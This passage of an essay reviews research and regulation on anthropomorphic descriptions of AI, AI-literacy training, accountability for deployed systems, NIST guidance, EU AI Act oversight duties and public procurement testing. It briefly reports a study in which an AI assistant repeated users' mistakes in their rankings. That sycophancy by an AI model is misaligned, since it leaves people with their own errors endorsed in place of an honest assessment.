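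In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who attended a short workshop were less likely to accept vague prompts and asked a language model more follow-up questions. But they were only slightly better overall than other pupils at telling vague prompts from precise ones, so part of the change may have been general caution. The result was even less clear in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), where adults played the part of a model in training. They scored higher on a measure of AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, but it also fell by 0.37 in the control group, whose materials also discussed AI's limitations.

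Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make a system seem less like a mind. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week learning to program Amazon's Alexa. Afterwards, the students considered Alexa more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human-like. They may have been right to think better of it, because they had seen what it could do.

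Training people to write prompts can improve the advice they get. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then consulted an AI assistant, which tended to repeat the mistakes in their rankings. Training reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. An executive could sensibly ask for an assessment of a plan before she reveals which option she prefers.

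In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues tested whether describing products in human terms makes them seem more trustworthy. They wrote short pitches for 16 fictitious products, each in a human-like and a mechanical version, and asked 954 people to choose between pairs of products. Overall, people were no more likely to choose a product described in human terms.

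Some results differed from the average. In the first of the two studies, words that attribute thinking to a product, such as "know" or "decide", did seem to attract people. Of those who chose a product called IntelliTrade, 64 per cent had read the human-like version of its pitch. Inie and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the combination of product and wording. Their participants chose between pitches of under 80 words and never used the products, so the research can't show whether hearing a system called "our digital colleague" for a year changes how carefully people check its work.

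### Remedies that rest mainly on advice

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, follows stricter rules of wording. She told Ball that she writes that models "are trained", not that they "learn", and that they generate output, not that they say things. She also searches her drafts for "AI" to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun. Bryson presents this as a way to keep a mental distance from chatbots, but she has not tested whether it improves anyone's decisions.

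Freire and colleagues also favour precise language, but point out that "was trained" can hide as much as "learned", since both omit who trained the model, on what data and for what purpose. For a buyer, the most useful change of wording may be to replace a description with a measurement. A board learns nothing about errors from either "it understands our policies" or "it processes our policies", but it can act on "it chose the right exclusion in 294 of 300 claims".

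The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose proposals Freire and colleagues discuss, suggests breaking the illusion that a chatbot is a human partner. The chatbot could begin with a short explanation of what it is, invite users to adjust its personality, or drop its role from time to time. People often respond socially to a system even when they know what it is, so these reminders may have a limited effect. In an office tool, users might also get used to dismissing them.

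Companies are commonly advised to name a person responsible for each system. The Open Contracting Partnership, for example, tells buyers to settle which role or team will be accountable and whether it has the capacity for oversight. This makes sense because a company can't hold software to account, and managers in the organisation-chart experiment were ready to assign some of the responsibility to the software. But that experiment didn't test whether naming someone improves the checking.

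The named person needs enough time and the authority to stop the system. Reading 400 letters a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, so one person can't properly approve them all. Someone who is blamed for every error but gets no credit for the hours saved also has good reason to hold back a system that works well. Making that person responsible for both the error rate and the cost per claim would reduce the temptation.

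### Official rules and guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, lists "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" such systems as a risk, alongside over-reliance and unjustified aversion, which may lead experts to deprive themselves and others of the benefits. The voluntary profile advises organisations not to extrapolate a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal assessments, and to record human-like features in its interface, such as human images or mentions of feelings.

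NIST also avoids calling false output "hallucination", a term that some commenters thought too human. It prefers "confabulation", which is a modest improvement because doctors use that word for the false memories of some patients with brain damage.

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses over-reliance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or override that output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not drafting letters about leaking pipes.

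These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that delays them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The duties were delayed partly so that technical standards could be ready first. Those standards may settle how a supplier can show that its design helps people resist over-reliance. The experiments suggest that such a design is hard to achieve.

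Public purchasing rules come closest to requiring a proper test. OMB's memorandum tells US agencies to test proposed systems, as far as practicable, before choosing one, and to write regular re-testing into the contract, for example every three or six months. It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, according to the OECD, and excludes national security systems. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, issued its own AI contract language ahead of formal rulemaking. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Informing procurement* recommends small proofs of concept, which can reveal risks before an agency commits a large sum.

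The American memorandum lets agencies have the supplier run the evaluation, as long as they monitor it closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. A private buyer should require more. An insurer that lets its supplier run the evaluation should at least choose the cases, keep the answer key and have its own specialists mark a random sample of the letters.
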